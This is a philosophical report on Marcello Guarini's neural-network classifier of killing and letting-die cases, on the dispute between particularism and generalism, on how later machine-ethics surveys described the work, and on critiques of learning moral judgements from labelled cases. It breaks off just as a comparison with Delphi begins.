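# The reception of Marcello Guarini's neural-network machine ethics, and how it compares with later systems that learn moral judgements

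## What did Guarini's networks do, and what did he conclude from them?

In the mid-2000s Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, began to publish experiments in which a small artificial neural network classifies short descriptions of killing and letting die as permissible or impermissible. A neural network is a program made of simple numerical units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Guarini built his networks to test a claim in a dispute among philosophers over whether moral judgement needs principles, not to give moral advice. The work belongs to machine ethics, where some researchers want robots for elder care or the battlefield to behave acceptably around people, but in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) he described his own aim as trying to understand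 better how human beings reason about ethics.

### The dispute over principles

Generalists hold that moral judgement depends on principles. Particularists deny this, on the grounds that what counts as a reason varies with context. Ordinary moral practice seems to support generalism, since to many people it appears full of principles such as keeping promises and not stealing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Particularists differ in how much they deny. Perhaps the strongest defensible version, according to the same encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism*, allows that some moral principles may exist but treats them as crutches that a morally sensitive person would not require. Jonathan Dancy, the particularist whom Guarini took as his main opponent, rejects moral standards of every kind, but he still thinks that moral questions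 have right answers and that people can find them without rules.

Guarini distinguishes two kinds of rule in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), his fullest analysis of the later experiments. A total standard settles the verdict by itself. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard and Jill killed Jack, then Jill did wrong, whatever else is true of the case. Under a contributory standard, a feature only counts for or against an action. If "killing is wrong" is a contributory standard, the killing counts against what Jill did, but her acting in self-defence counts in favour and may outweigh it. Guarini fixes only whether a feature counts for or against an action and lets its weight vary from case to case, whereas some philosophers fix the weight too.

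Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith asked particularists how anyone could learn the difference between right and wrong if no general pattern connects the right acts. Dancy answered a similar charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). The charge is that we acquire moral concepts from instances, and that only a generalist can accept the similarities those instances would need to share. Dancy argued that the inference is unsound, and suggested that neural networks might show how such learning could work. A trained network can classify new cases even though nobody has written a moral rule into it. It does follow other rules, such as the equations that set its weights, but those have no moral content. Guarini set out to test Dancy's suggestion with an actual network.

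### How the network reads a case

Guarini's moral case classifier is a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one piece at a time and keeps a copy of its previous internal state as a short memory. It has eight input units, 24 hidden units between input and output, 24 context units that hold the memory, and one output unit. He could not get it to train reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units.

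Each phrase enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers. There is one vector for each of the two people (Jack and Jill), the two actions (killing and allowing to die), the six motives and the eight consequences. Every description contains an agent, an action and a second agent, and may also include motives, consequences or both.

Suppose the case is "Jill kills Jack in self-defence". The network first receives the vector for Jill, computes the values of its hidden units, and copies them to the context units. When it receives the vector for "kills", the hidden units combine that vector with the stored values, so their new state reflects both words. The network copies this state too, and repeats the process until the last phrase has gone in. The hidden units then represent the whole case, and the output unit turns that representation into a single number. The target is 1 for a permissible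 act and −1 for an impermissible one. A companion chapter, *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013), gives some sample cases. The target is −1 for "Jill kills Jack to make money" and for a case in which Jack, out of revenge, allows Jill to die. It is 1 for a case in which Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and many innocent lives are saved.

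Guarini tried two ways of training. In straight training, the target stays at zero until the network has received the entire case. In subcase training, the network must output a verdict on each meaningful part of the case as it receives it. Some networks that could not learn at all with straight training learned with subcase training, which was also always faster where both methods worked. All the 2013 results come from networks trained on subcases, which affects how much can be concluded from them.

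### Changing a verdict

Guarini published a smaller experiment in 2006. According to the ethicist Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, Guarini trained the network on 22 cases and ran another 38 through it, with fairly good results. In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, Guarini (2006) concluded that a network might be able to classify cases in nontrivial ways without using moral principles, but that reclassification, which means changing one's verdict on a case after comparing it with other cases, was "more problematic".

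People often do this by using contrast cases, which differ in only one feature. In the first of Guarini's examples, a large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and the people inside can save themselves only by killing him. In the second they need only wound him gravely, and in the third they need only ask him to exert himself a little. Someone unsure about the killing might come to accept it by considering the wounding, since both do the man serious harm to save many lives. It would be almost perverse to argue from the polite request to the killing. Because the rest of the story stays the same, the comparison shows which feature affects the judgement, and a person who finds no relevant difference between two cases is under some pressure to judge them alike.

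Guarini's main example of a changed verdict comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 defence of abortion. In her thought experiment, you wake up in hospital connected to a famous violinist, because music lovers have kidnapped you to keep him alive, and he will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson suggested that this resembles pregnancy after rape, because in both cases force has made one life dependent on another. Some people at first accept disconnecting the violinist but condemn the abortion, then see the likeness and change their minds about the abortion. Guarini points out that their original position contained no contradiction. But once they grant that the cases are alike in the ways that matter, they must either find a difference that justifies the two verdicts or revise one of them.

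The classifier has no equivalent of that step. It takes in one case at a time and returns a number, and no part of it compares two verdicts, detects a mismatch and repairs it. Retraining could alter a verdict, but Guarini doubts that people learn a new moral concept by retraining on a whole set of cases, since they often come to see things differently all at once. In the 2013 work he asked only whether the network's internal states contain anything that this kind of revision could use.

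### The burden cases

For this he used 59 training cases and 267 test cases. He trained the classifier to label letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, as in the violinist case. He trained it to label killing to escape such a burden as impermissible, which is how opponents of abortion after rape see that act. Guarini takes no side on abortion; he chose the verdicts to mimic a position that some people hold. Each kind of case supplied 4 of the training cases and 33 of the test cases. The network labelled all of these killings impermissible and all of these cases of letting die permissible.

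Guarini then examined the hidden units. Their 24 values for each case can be treated as coordinates, so the 326 cases become points in a 24-dimensional space. He used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most. The permissible cases lie on one side of zero along the first of these directions, and the impermissible cases lie on the other. The training did not specify which cases were similar, so this arrangement resulted from learning the verdicts.

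In one unusual case, as worded in the companion chapter, Jill kills Jack to obtain freedom from an imposed burden, and the results are freedom from being bedridden for nine months and freedom from an invasion of privacy. The network labelled the case impermissible, and along the first direction it falls with the other impermissible cases. But when Guarini measured its distance from each group as a whole, it was closer to the permissible group.

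Guarini used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group relative to how widely the group spreads in that direction. In a village strung out along a valley road, for example, a house a mile up the hillside is further from the centre by this measure than a house a mile along the road, which may still belong to the village. The distance is √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)), where x is the point, m is the group's mean and S is its covariance matrix, which records the spread in every direction. He is not committed to this measure and says that another may turn out to be better.

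A case can lie nearer to the permissible cases in the network's hidden representation and still be classified as impermissible, because the output unit responds to only one direction in that space, whereas distance depends on all of them. Guarini proposes that the network's two stages weight the features differently. In the first stage, which produces the hidden representation, escape from the burden outweighs the killing. In the second, which turns the representation into a verdict, the killing outweighs the escape. Each feature favours the same verdict in both stages, and only the weights change.

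If something similar happens in people, it would help to explain how an opponent of abortion after rape can find the violinist example persuasive. Their verdict on abortion would conflict with a sense, formed without conscious reasoning, that the two cases are alike. The classifier only produces the representation. Some other process would have to use it to revise anything.

### Contributory standards or indivisible wholes

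Like contributory standards, this explanation treats the killing and the escape from the burden as separate, opposing considerations. A holist, who thinks the force of a reason depends on the whole context, could reject this description. On the strongest version of holism, killing to escape a burden is a single, indivisible consideration against the act, and it makes no sense to ask what either part contributes.

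Guarini ran two tests that bear on this. When he gave the network "Jack kills Jill" or "Jill kills Jack" with no motive or consequence, it returned impermissible. He then replaced the verb with a vector that the network had never met in training, a sort of blank, and added that freedom from an imposed burden results. This time it returned permissible. (At one point the paper has the burden outweighing the killing in the final verdict on the combined case. That looks like a slip, since the counts given further on have every such case coming out impermissible.)

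A holist could reply that the two features have separate effects when they occur apart but not when they occur together. Guarini answers that this would leave the arrangement of the cases unexplained. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents reliably move a case towards the impermissible end of the first direction. Self-defence, the relief of extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden move it the other way. If killing to escape an imposed burden were an indivisible whole, it would be unclear why it lies closer to the permissible cases than to killings for money or revenge. An imbalance in the examples cannot be the reason, because the burden appears equally often in permissible and impermissible cases.

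This is reasonable evidence about one network, though weaker than it first appears. Subcase training sets target verdicts partway through a description, and every description opens with an agent, an action and a second agent. "Jack kills Jill" was never in the training set as a complete case, but the network may well have been trained to give a verdict on those opening words. The main conclusion has a similar problem. Training a network on verdicts part by part encourages it to give each part a separate effect on the verdict, so the separate contributions Guarini found may partly result from the training. The same analysis of a network trained by the straight method, where one can be trained, would be a useful comparison. The blank-verb test also needs a control, because Guarini does not report what the network returns for the blank verb with no consequence attached. And since Mahalanobis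 distance depends on spread, a loosely scattered group will count as near to more points than a tight one, which could account for part of the result.

The network results do little to rule out Dancy's view, because he does not hold the indivisible-whole view. He accepts that a feature can have a default direction, which the context may reverse or cancel. Guarini relies mostly on argument against him. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) he had already doubted whether Dancy's particularism can explain why the similarity between cases comes in degrees. The 2013 paper adds an objection to the way Dancy identifies defaults. For Dancy, a feature needs explaining only when it departs from its default direction. But Guarini's colleagues often press him to explain why killing should still count against the act in the cave, when so many lives depend on it. He answers that the killing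 resembles the grave wounding far more than it resembles the polite request, which would be hard to understand if saving lives had cancelled the badness of killing.

Guarini also makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on the networks. People can classify cases they have never met. If features carried no tendencies from one case to the next, he says, we would have to learn each verdict separately and would be "massive lookup tables". This seems to be the stronger part of his case, but it counts only against extreme forms of holism and is compatible with Dancy's defaults. The remaining disagreement between the two philosophers is fairly small. Guarini accepts that other features can strengthen or weaken a consideration, and even that some conditions can cancel it. But he thinks the list of such conditions must be "surveyable", meaning short enough to use in practical reasoning, and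 Dancy thinks no such list is available.

Guarini also imagines a middle position, in which features have strong tendencies that can be described mathematically and that learners need, but these tendencies have too many exceptions to list in words. He sees no reason to believe this of the classifier in its current form. The experiments therefore support Dancy's suggestion only in part. A network can learn to sort simple cases without anyone stating a moral rule, but it may still rely on contributory standards implicit in its weights.

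Guarini calls the 2013 paper largely speculative and does not claim that a network of 57 units resembles a brain. In the companion chapter he describes the classifier as a "crude, simplistic, toy-like approximation" of fast, unreflective judgement, but defends such models as clear enough to allow specific criticism. He illustrates perhaps the most serious limit with two cases, Jack raping Jill and Huey enslaving Dewey. The descriptions have no phrase in common, yet anyone with the concept of autonomy can see that both acts violate it. The classifier lacks that concept and cannot infer it, because Guarini supplied all the relevant features in the input.

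## How did Wallach, Allen and later surveys describe the work?

Writers on machine ethics have mostly presented Guarini's moral case classifier as an early example of one approach to building a moral machine. They classify the approaches by where the machine's ethics comes from. In a top-down approach, designers give the machine explicit moral rules or a moral theory. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples or experience. A hybrid approach combines learning with explicit principles. This division became standard largely through Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, whose book *Moral Machines* (2009) gives each approach its own chapter.

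### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

Allen came to the subject from the philosophy of science and mind. In an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he recalled that he had first asked whether a computer could carry out the ethical theories of Kant or Bentham. That question later became the top-down approach. In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) credit a 1991 paper by James Gips and a 2000 paper by Allen and colleagues with the two basic approaches, top-down and bottom-up. They describe a bottom-up machine as one that tries out courses of action, receives rewards for praiseworthy behaviour and learns from them. Wallach (2007) listed evolution, developmental psychology and learning theories as inspirations for this approach, along with an engineer's ordinary fine-tuning of a system. Guarini's network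 belongs in this category because it learns from examples, but it is atypical because it receives a verdict with every training case and never acts.

Wallach and Allen argued that neither approach is enough alone. They called top-down ethical theorising "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions", in a passage Peter Danielson quotes in his review of *Moral Machines* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They also doubted that anyone could reduce ethics to a consistent set of laws, given how complex people's moral intuitions are. In their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) describe the practical difficulties. A machine that maximises well-being has to predict the consequences of each option, decide how far ahead to count them and find some measure of well-being. One that follows rules needs a way to settle conflicts between them, and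 every exception makes a rule longer.

Learning has different weaknesses. According to the same survey, a machine needs consistently labelled data, and even then it may learn the wrong rules or fail on cases unlike its training examples. Vishwanath and Slavkovik say in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025) that designers have no control over what a bottom-up agent learns.

*Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009), a chapter of *Moral Machines*, therefore turns to a hybrid of the two approaches and treats virtues as a natural example. A designer can describe courage explicitly, much as a theory would, but people become courageous largely through practice. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point with a comparison adapted from an earlier paper by Allen, Iva Smit and Wallach, in which children learn basic values from their parents before they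 learn from their own experience. Wallach, Allen and Franklin thought that even a good hybrid reasoner might fall short in social settings, where a machine would also need such things as empathy and some grasp of other minds, though a machine with a narrow job might need none of these.

Danielson thought the case against top-down design was overstated. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had already programmed the principle of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects of a good aim but not as means to it. They based the program on judgements about runaway-trolley cases that people from many backgrounds share, and it gives reasons a human can follow. Danielson also warned that a framework can strongly influence later work in a field this young. Something like this seems to have happened with Guarini's work, since the scheme draws attention to how his network reached its verdicts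 and leaves out why he built it.

### Wallach's account

Wallach's 2007 article briefly describes the 2006 network as "an introductory experiment" in getting a neural network to make simple ethical decisions. Most cases came in two versions, with the names exchanged, and Wallach explains why this matters. If Jack kills for money in the training set and Jill never does, the network might treat the name Jack as part of what makes the act wrong, and judge the same act less severely when Jill does it. Wallach leaves open whether larger sets of examples would remove such biases.

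That much is fair, and the caution about matched cases is useful, but Wallach's account of the network's main weakness is less accurate. Wallach writes that it "showed no aptitude for the reassembly of cases", and explains that it could not deduce a principle or give a rationale for its verdicts. "Reassembly" is probably a slip for "reclassification", which was Guarini's subject, but the explanation also describes a different ability. Someone who notices how closely the violinist case resembles pregnancy after rape may change their mind without being able to state any principle. And a program could print out the features behind each of its verdicts and still have no means of revising them.

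The two abilities are connected. People who change a verdict can often point to the similarity that persuaded them, and Wallach reports that Guarini considered the missing ability essential for more developed moral machines. But a particularist would not regard the failure to deduce a principle as a defect. Wallach therefore counts this failure against the network, although whether it was a defect was in dispute in the debate Guarini had entered. Wallach never mentions that debate in the passage, although a footnote gives the title of Guarini's paper, which begins with the word "Particularism".

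The omission is understandable because Wallach was surveying prospects for building moral agents, and he, Allen and Franklin later described the initial goals of machine ethics as "practical, not theoretical". For that purpose, Guarini's experiment was a first prototype with an obvious gap, although Guarini considered the gap a finding.

### Casuist, particularist or hybrid?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* uses Guarini's 2006 network as its example of a bottom-up approach, under casuistry, or reasoning from case to case. According to the entry, the network learns from "known correct answers to ethical dilemmas" and should then be able to solve new dilemmas on its own. The entry criticises the network over reclassification and adds that Guarini himself admits casuistry alone is not enough for machine ethics.

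The entry's description is closer to Guarini than Wallach's version is, because it identifies the right problem, but its explanation is only partly convincing. It attributes the problem to a lack of adequate reflection and of an exact representation of the situation. The lack of reflection fits, but a more exact description of each case would not let the classifier compare its verdicts.

"Casuistry" is also a loose description of what the network does. A casuist finds an earlier case that resembles the new one and argues from the resemblance. Truth-Teller, a program Kevin Ashley and Bruce McLaren wrote in the 1990s, works much more like this. It compares dilemmas about whether to tell the truth or lie, and sets out the relevant similarities and differences. Guarini's classifier does not look up earlier cases when it classifies a new one, and its training cases affect the verdict only through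 the network's weights.

The phrase "known correct answers" is more misleading. In the burden experiments, at least, the verdicts were ones that some people hold, and Guarini did not endorse them as correct. The encyclopedia entry applies this distinction when it criticises other systems. It objects to MoralDM, whose designers check it against what most people decide in psychological studies, because a majority view shows only what people judge to be right. It objects to the hybrid model of Wallach, Allen and Franklin on similar grounds, because the model describes how humans make moral decisions, not how machines should. The entry does not make this criticism of Guarini, although his network is intentionally just as descriptive.

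The 2020 survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues is more thorough. They classified 49 papers by ethical theory, general approach and technology. They also restored the background, describing Guarini as exploring whether neural networks can implement particularist ethics, a possibility Dancy had occasionally hinted at. They listed his paper under particularism with only one other, the paper on Truth-Teller.

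Tolmeijer and colleagues classify Guarini's work under particularism, the view he was questioning. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* he presented his networks explicitly to raise concerns about Dancy's hint. Tolmeijer and colleagues also explain that a particularist machine would be hard to build because either its designers would have to train it on every possible case, which is impossible, or it would have to extend what it has learned to new cases without generalising. Guarini's classifier does extend its verdicts to new cases, but if his later analysis is right, it relies on contributory standards to do so, which would make it at best a doubtful example of particularism.

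In their survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues also call the 2006 network a hybrid, whereas the encyclopedia calls it bottom-up. The hybrid label is odd by their own definitions, because they count neural networks as a bottom-up technology, record no other technology for Guarini, and mention no explicit principle in their summary of his paper that could serve as the top-down part. If his choice of which features to encode counted as that part, almost any classifier with hand-coded inputs would be a hybrid, and the term would be of little use. However, two computer scientists assessed this part of the classification, and the team sent a draft to 45 of the researchers whose systems it covered, 18 of whom replied.

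Zhong and colleagues, whose 2025 survey also cites Guarini's 2006 paper, concede that whether a system counts as "bottom-up" or "hybrid" may depend on who is classifying it. That is surely true of some systems, but "bottom-up" seems the better label for Guarini's system by either survey's definitions.

All these descriptions rest on the 2006 experiment. Tolmeijer and colleagues covered only one paper per author where several described similar systems, and they admit that this does not do full justice to Guarini's work on explaining the decisions of such networks. Wallach and the encyclopedia mention the network's main weakness but not Guarini's later analysis of the hidden units. This is a large omission because that analysis bears directly on the dispute with Dancy.

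The surveys show that Guarini's experiment was unusual when he published it. Most of the systems in the 2020 survey are top-down. Only about a tenth rely on learning alone, and Guarini's is the earliest of those. By 2025, bottom-up and hybrid methods had become the usual choice for training a system to follow an ethical theory, according to Vishwanath and Slavkovik, who still use the division from Allen, Smit and Wallach. Zhong and colleagues also see growing support for data-driven work but are wary of it. In sensitive cases they would let data supplement explicit principles or serve as a last resort, which is close to the hybrid that Wallach and Allen recommended.

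### From classifying cases to learning virtues

Don Howard and Ioan Muntean made the most ambitious attempt to build on the classifier in 2017. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) reports that they took inspiration from Guarini's approach to classification and set out to design artificial moral agents with learned virtues, meaning stable dispositions to act in certain ways. They adopted the philosopher Julia Annas's idea that people acquire virtue as they acquire a practical skill such as playing the piano. They also drew on the moral functionalism of Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, two of the philosophers who had challenged particularists over moral learning.

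Guarini trained one network at a time, with a structure he had fixed in advance. Howard and Muntean proposed to evolve populations of networks. An evolutionary algorithm would score each network for fitness, favour the better ones, and alter their numerical settings, the way they learn and the pattern of their connections from one generation to the next. They hoped to produce an agent with "a minimal and optimal set of virtues" that could handle a large enough range of problems.

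Stenseke found this promising in theory but unworkable in practice. So much is free to vary that the search has unlimited dimensions and would require an enormous amount of computation. More computing power would not necessarily help, because the process is highly random and the definition of fitness is ambiguous, so a morally excellent agent might never appear. The ambiguity about fitness seems the deeper problem. Guarini could define success exactly because he had written a verdict for every training case. An evolutionary search for virtue needs some measure of how virtuous a network is, which is most of what a moral theory would have to provide.

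He also complained that Howard and Muntean left out crucial details of the implementation. They gave only fragmentary results, from an experiment in which networks learn to spot anomalies in moral data. He therefore thought it unclear how their agents would work in any moral environment beyond the classification tasks that Guarini had already studied.

Stenseke is one of the few who cite Guarini's 2013 papers as well as his 2006 one, and he correctly places the work between generalism and particularism. He also says that the networks deal with the ambiguity of moral language, which is less accurate because Guarini's fixed input vectors left no ambiguity to resolve.

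Stenseke's own model draws on Guarini's classification method, among other sources. Neural networks serve as virtues, taking in a situation and determining what the agent does. The agent then learns from whether its action raised or lowered its *eudaimonia*, the Greek term for flourishing, which here means a reward that the designer defines. Stenseke tested the design in BridgeWorld, a simulated world in which a population of agents must balance cooperation against self-interest to prosper, and reported that they learned to cope with its cooperation problems. The networks do more than label cases, because their outputs have consequences for the agents. But the designer still makes the basic moral choice by deciding what counts as flourishing, much as Guarini did by writing the verdicts.

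## Can right and wrong be learned from classified cases?

A designer who writes the verdicts has to decide what to base them on and which facts about each case to give the machine. Much of the criticism of learning ethics from cases concerns these two choices. Some critics name Guarini, and others write about machine learning in general. The distinction matters because he claimed much less for his network than most builders of moral machines claim for theirs.

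### Who picks out the relevant features?

Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, criticised a group of systems, including Guarini's, for assuming that the morally important details, such as whether a soldier is surrendering, are already available. A robot has to work these out from its sensors, from what people tell it and from what it knows about the world. If it gets them wrong, it may behave badly even if its ethics are good.

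Briggs imagines a robot with one rule, not to knock down any tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. It refuses a direct order to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else. But when the operator tells it to go straight ahead, it drives into the tower because it cannot infer what going straight will do. Once the designers fix that, the operator claims that the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. A robot that relies on its own sensors can still be deceived by the lie that the owner has given the tower away. A robot that stops accepting its operator's claims after any improper order is useless to people who have merely forgotten which tower is which.

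This robot follows a rule its designers wrote, so the difficulty is not limited to learning from cases. Briggs also grants in a footnote that Guarini was only modelling moral judgement, not controlling a robot. The point is an accurate but fairly mild criticism of the moral case classifier.

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, makes a related point that matters more for Guarini: if people hand a machine the relevant features of a situation, they have done a crucial part of the moral work for it. He draws on philosophers influenced by Aristotle, who think that moral competence requires a practical skill of recognising which features matter and how. Graff directs this criticism at rule-based systems, and cites Guarini's network while discussing neural networks that extract features from raw input, which he considers more promising. But Guarini gave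 his network the motives and consequences he expected it to use, so the criticism applies to it too.

This weakens the experiment as a test of particularism. If much of moral skill lies in noticing what matters, a network that starts from a short, fixed list of features skips the part that is hardest to put into rules. The fixed list may also help explain why contributory standards describe the network so well, since they might have described a network that had to find the features itself much less well.

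Guarini accepts the limitation and sketches a remedy. A separate system, which he calls a supplemental information extractor, would infer what a description leaves out and pass a fuller version to the classifier. This works only for features that appeared in the classifier's training cases. To handle a new concept such as autonomy, the extractor would have to learn to detect it, and the classifier would need further training on some cases that mention it. Guarini says only that this training *might* be quick (his emphasis). He sees a deeper problem in that information passes only from the extractor to the classifier, whereas a person's verdict on a case may affect whether they think autonomy is at stake. He calls the proposal "certainly too simplistic", which seems right.

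### What people judge and what is right

Even a machine that received every relevant feature would learn only the verdicts that people gave it. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, point out that "values" can mean what people happen to prefer or the ethical principles that they can defend. Their argument concerns machine learning in general and relies on the gap between "is" and "ought", the principle that no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a normative conclusion of the relevant kind. The fact that many people find deception unethical, for example, does not imply that it is unethical. Their cautionary example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it replied with similar ones until Microsoft shut it down.

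A designer could try to close the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values, but that premise needs its own defence. The designer could instead take the labels from better judges, such as professional ethicists, but Kim and colleagues cite research in which ethicists' intuitions are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's. They conclude that designers need independent principles even to evaluate the training data. They concede that learning from cases does not automatically commit the fallacy, since such principles could validate what the machine has learned. In their own hybrid design, all the moral standards come from explicit principles, and machine learning only helps to establish the facts to which those principles apply.

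Little of this applies to Guarini, who does not endorse the verdicts and considers his general approach compatible with both relativist and non-relativist ethics. But Dancy's suggestion faces a difficulty, because the classifier should be able to learn a wicked set of verdicts as easily as a decent one. If someone reversed every label, the network could probably fit the new set by changing only the sign of the weights that lead to its output unit. Its success therefore does not explain how a learner could discover which verdicts are correct. This difficulty does not support generalism, because bad teachers can also teach bad principles.

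Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, accept that a machine will learn what people judge, and try to improve those judgements. Their test case is a surgeon woken at three in the morning with a few minutes to decide which patient should receive a kidney. They propose to ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should and should not count. They would then ask people to choose between pairs of patients for whom those features conflict, and train a model on the choices. Finally, they would estimate what the same people would choose if they were informed, rational and impartial. They could measure the effect of ignorance, for instance, by giving participants different amounts of information. They treat these idealised judgements as evidence about what is right, without assuming that the judgements make anything right.

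This response is sensible, but it doesn't close the gap. To correct for bias, the researchers need a list of features that should not count, and they get it partly from another survey. In their preliminary results, the great majority of participants excluded race, gender and religion but disagreed about criminal records and the number of dependants. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that a survey alone cannot settle which features should matter. They can still hold people to standards those people already accept, which a tired surgeon might well find helpful.

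### Two rules that fit the same cases

Even if every label is correct, the training cases do not determine the verdict on a new case. Graff takes this argument from Wittgenstein, who observed that any finite set of examples is compatible with indefinitely many ways of continuing them. An invented example in the style of Guarini's cases illustrates the problem. Under rule A, killing is impermissible unless the killer acts in self-defence. Under rule B, killing is impermissible if, and only if, the motive is money or revenge.

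| Case | Label | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack to make money | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Jack kills Jill out of revenge | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Jack kills Jill to relieve her extreme suffering | New case, no label | Impermissible | Permissible |

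Both rules match all three labels, and adding more killings with the same motives wouldn't distinguish them. Yet they differ greatly, since only rule B permits killing for fun. If someone now labels the fourth case permissible, rule A fails, but adding an exception for relieving extreme suffering makes it fit all four cases. The amended rule still disagrees with rule B about killing to defend the innocent. The labels alone can't decide between such rules. In a neural network, the result also depends on the structure, the starting weights and the training method.

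Graff gives the example of a care robot whose patient must avoid gluten but sometimes forgets. From examples, the robot learns to intervene when the patient tries to buy bread. A person would understand that the aim is to prevent harm from gluten, but the robot may have learned only to react to things shaped like bread. If so, it will interfere needlessly when gluten-free bread becomes available. Graff thinks people usually avoid such mistakes because they share a biology and an upbringing, which help them see the point of an example.

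Guarini's network generalised to new burden cases as he intended, and exchanging the names in the 2006 cases helped to exclude rules that favour Jack over Jill. The fixed list of features also helps, because it limits the number of possible cases. With two arrangements of the names, two actions and 14 motives and consequences that may each be present or absent, there are at most 2 × 2 × 2¹⁴ = 65,536 descriptions, ignoring order. Someone could in principle label them all, though many would be absurd, and then no two rules that fit the labels could differ on any case. Outside such a fixed list, new kinds of case keep appearing. Even Guarini's blank verb was such a case, because the network classified it although no label had fixed what the classification should be.

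The argument also supports Guarini to some extent. If past cases alone never determine the next verdict, a successful learner must have tendencies that carry over between cases, as Guarini argues against the extreme holists. Graff also grants that a trained network could in principle do the right thing as well as a good person, or better. He worries that nobody could reliably predict this from its test results, whereas people give reasons and respond to correction in ways that others recognise.

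That is a fair reason for caution about deploying such a machine, though it matters less for a model of how people classify cases. Graff is less convincing when he says that we cannot ask a neural network to imagine a situation from another person's point of view. By 2024, people could ask a chatbot to do that, though Graff could reply that a fluent answer is poor evidence of understanding.

### Verdicts and reasons

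Graff notes that a training label marks an act only as wrong, or as wrong to some degree, whereas a person who corrects a child also suggests what was wrong about the act, perhaps by asking how the child would feel in the victim's place. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg object that a system trained to predict which acts people judge wrong cannot explain why people judge those acts wrong, "much less why they are wrong". They think this is especially serious in law, war and medicine, where people deserve to know why a decision went against them.

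They mainly criticise deep learning in which the programmer supplies no moral categories. They cite Guarini among those who tried to solve the problems of this approach, and add that others have questioned whether such attempts succeeded. But his network had human categories from the start, which makes it more like their own kidney project. These categories help in studying the reasons for a verdict. Guarini could investigate what self-defence contributes to a verdict because self-defence was one of the inputs.

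His reply to the objection depends on distinguishing implicit from explicit standards. A contributory standard is implicit when it exists only in the network's weights. It becomes explicit when another process extracts that information and represents it, as when a person says that killing counts against an act. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* presents short, usable standards of this kind as attempts to state how cases can be similar.

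Guarini adds that the extracting process can go wrong. Someone might sincerely claim that killing to escape a burden is just like killing for money, and then notice that the two cases strike them as quite different. Guarini thinks this mismatch could surprise them, and that reflection might in turn change which cases seem similar.

This is a plausible picture of human moral thought, but accepting it means conceding a good deal to generalists. The classifier by itself gives no reasons. In the experiments, the "further process" was Guarini himself, who examined the hidden units with statistical tools. If extraction can fail, a stated reason may have little to do with what produced the verdict. Even an accurate reason would only explain the verdict, without showing that it was right. The network may have learned to count killing heavily against Jill's act, but whether killing should count so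 heavily is a separate question. Guarini also expects people to appeal to explicit standards when they reflect and argue about similar cases. A classifier trained on cases would then model only part of moral thought, and generalists have the stronger claim about the rest.

### The case for starting from cases

Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, still argues that developers should build moral machines "bottom-up", by which he means more than training on labelled cases. He wants developers to pay close attention to the human practice in which the machine will work, including the parts that have nothing to do with morality. He also shares one of the critics' worries, that a machine trained on labelled examples can be sensitive only to what its curated data contain.

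Stenseke also argues that designers gain little by starting from a theory. He imagines a community that agrees completely on one moral theory and hires experts to build a machine that follows it. The experts must choose an interpretation of the theory, decide how it should guide decisions, turn that into an algorithm and make the algorithm work in a particular setting. At every step the machine can depart from what the community had in mind. Two very different machines can therefore fit the same theory, just as two rules can fit the same cases. This suggests that starting from a theory has similar problems to learning from cases, though it doesn't rebut the objections to the latter.

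In *Towards practical ethics for AI*, Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues (2026) defend learning from experience more directly. They argue that if there were clear rules to follow, AI would have shown long ago how to avoid bias, manipulation and harm. They suggest that moral norms could instead emerge from ethical reasoning about particular situations in different domains and evolve over time. They propose a framework that derives practical ethical rules from experience and illustrate it with medical case studies.

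Explicit rules would improve on a bare verdict. A doctor who saw rule B written down would notice at once that it permits killing for fun, but might miss the same rule if it were implicit in a network's weights until somebody tested a case that revealed it. However, the doctor would reject the rule because of a moral view that did not come from the training cases.

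## How does the work compare with Delphi and later systems that learn from human judgements?

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Delphi, a neural network that reads a short description in ordinary English and returns a moral verdict. Like Guarini's moral case classifier, it learned from verdicts people supplied. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two systems, so the one below is this report's own, based on what each system's makers reported.

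### How Delphi works

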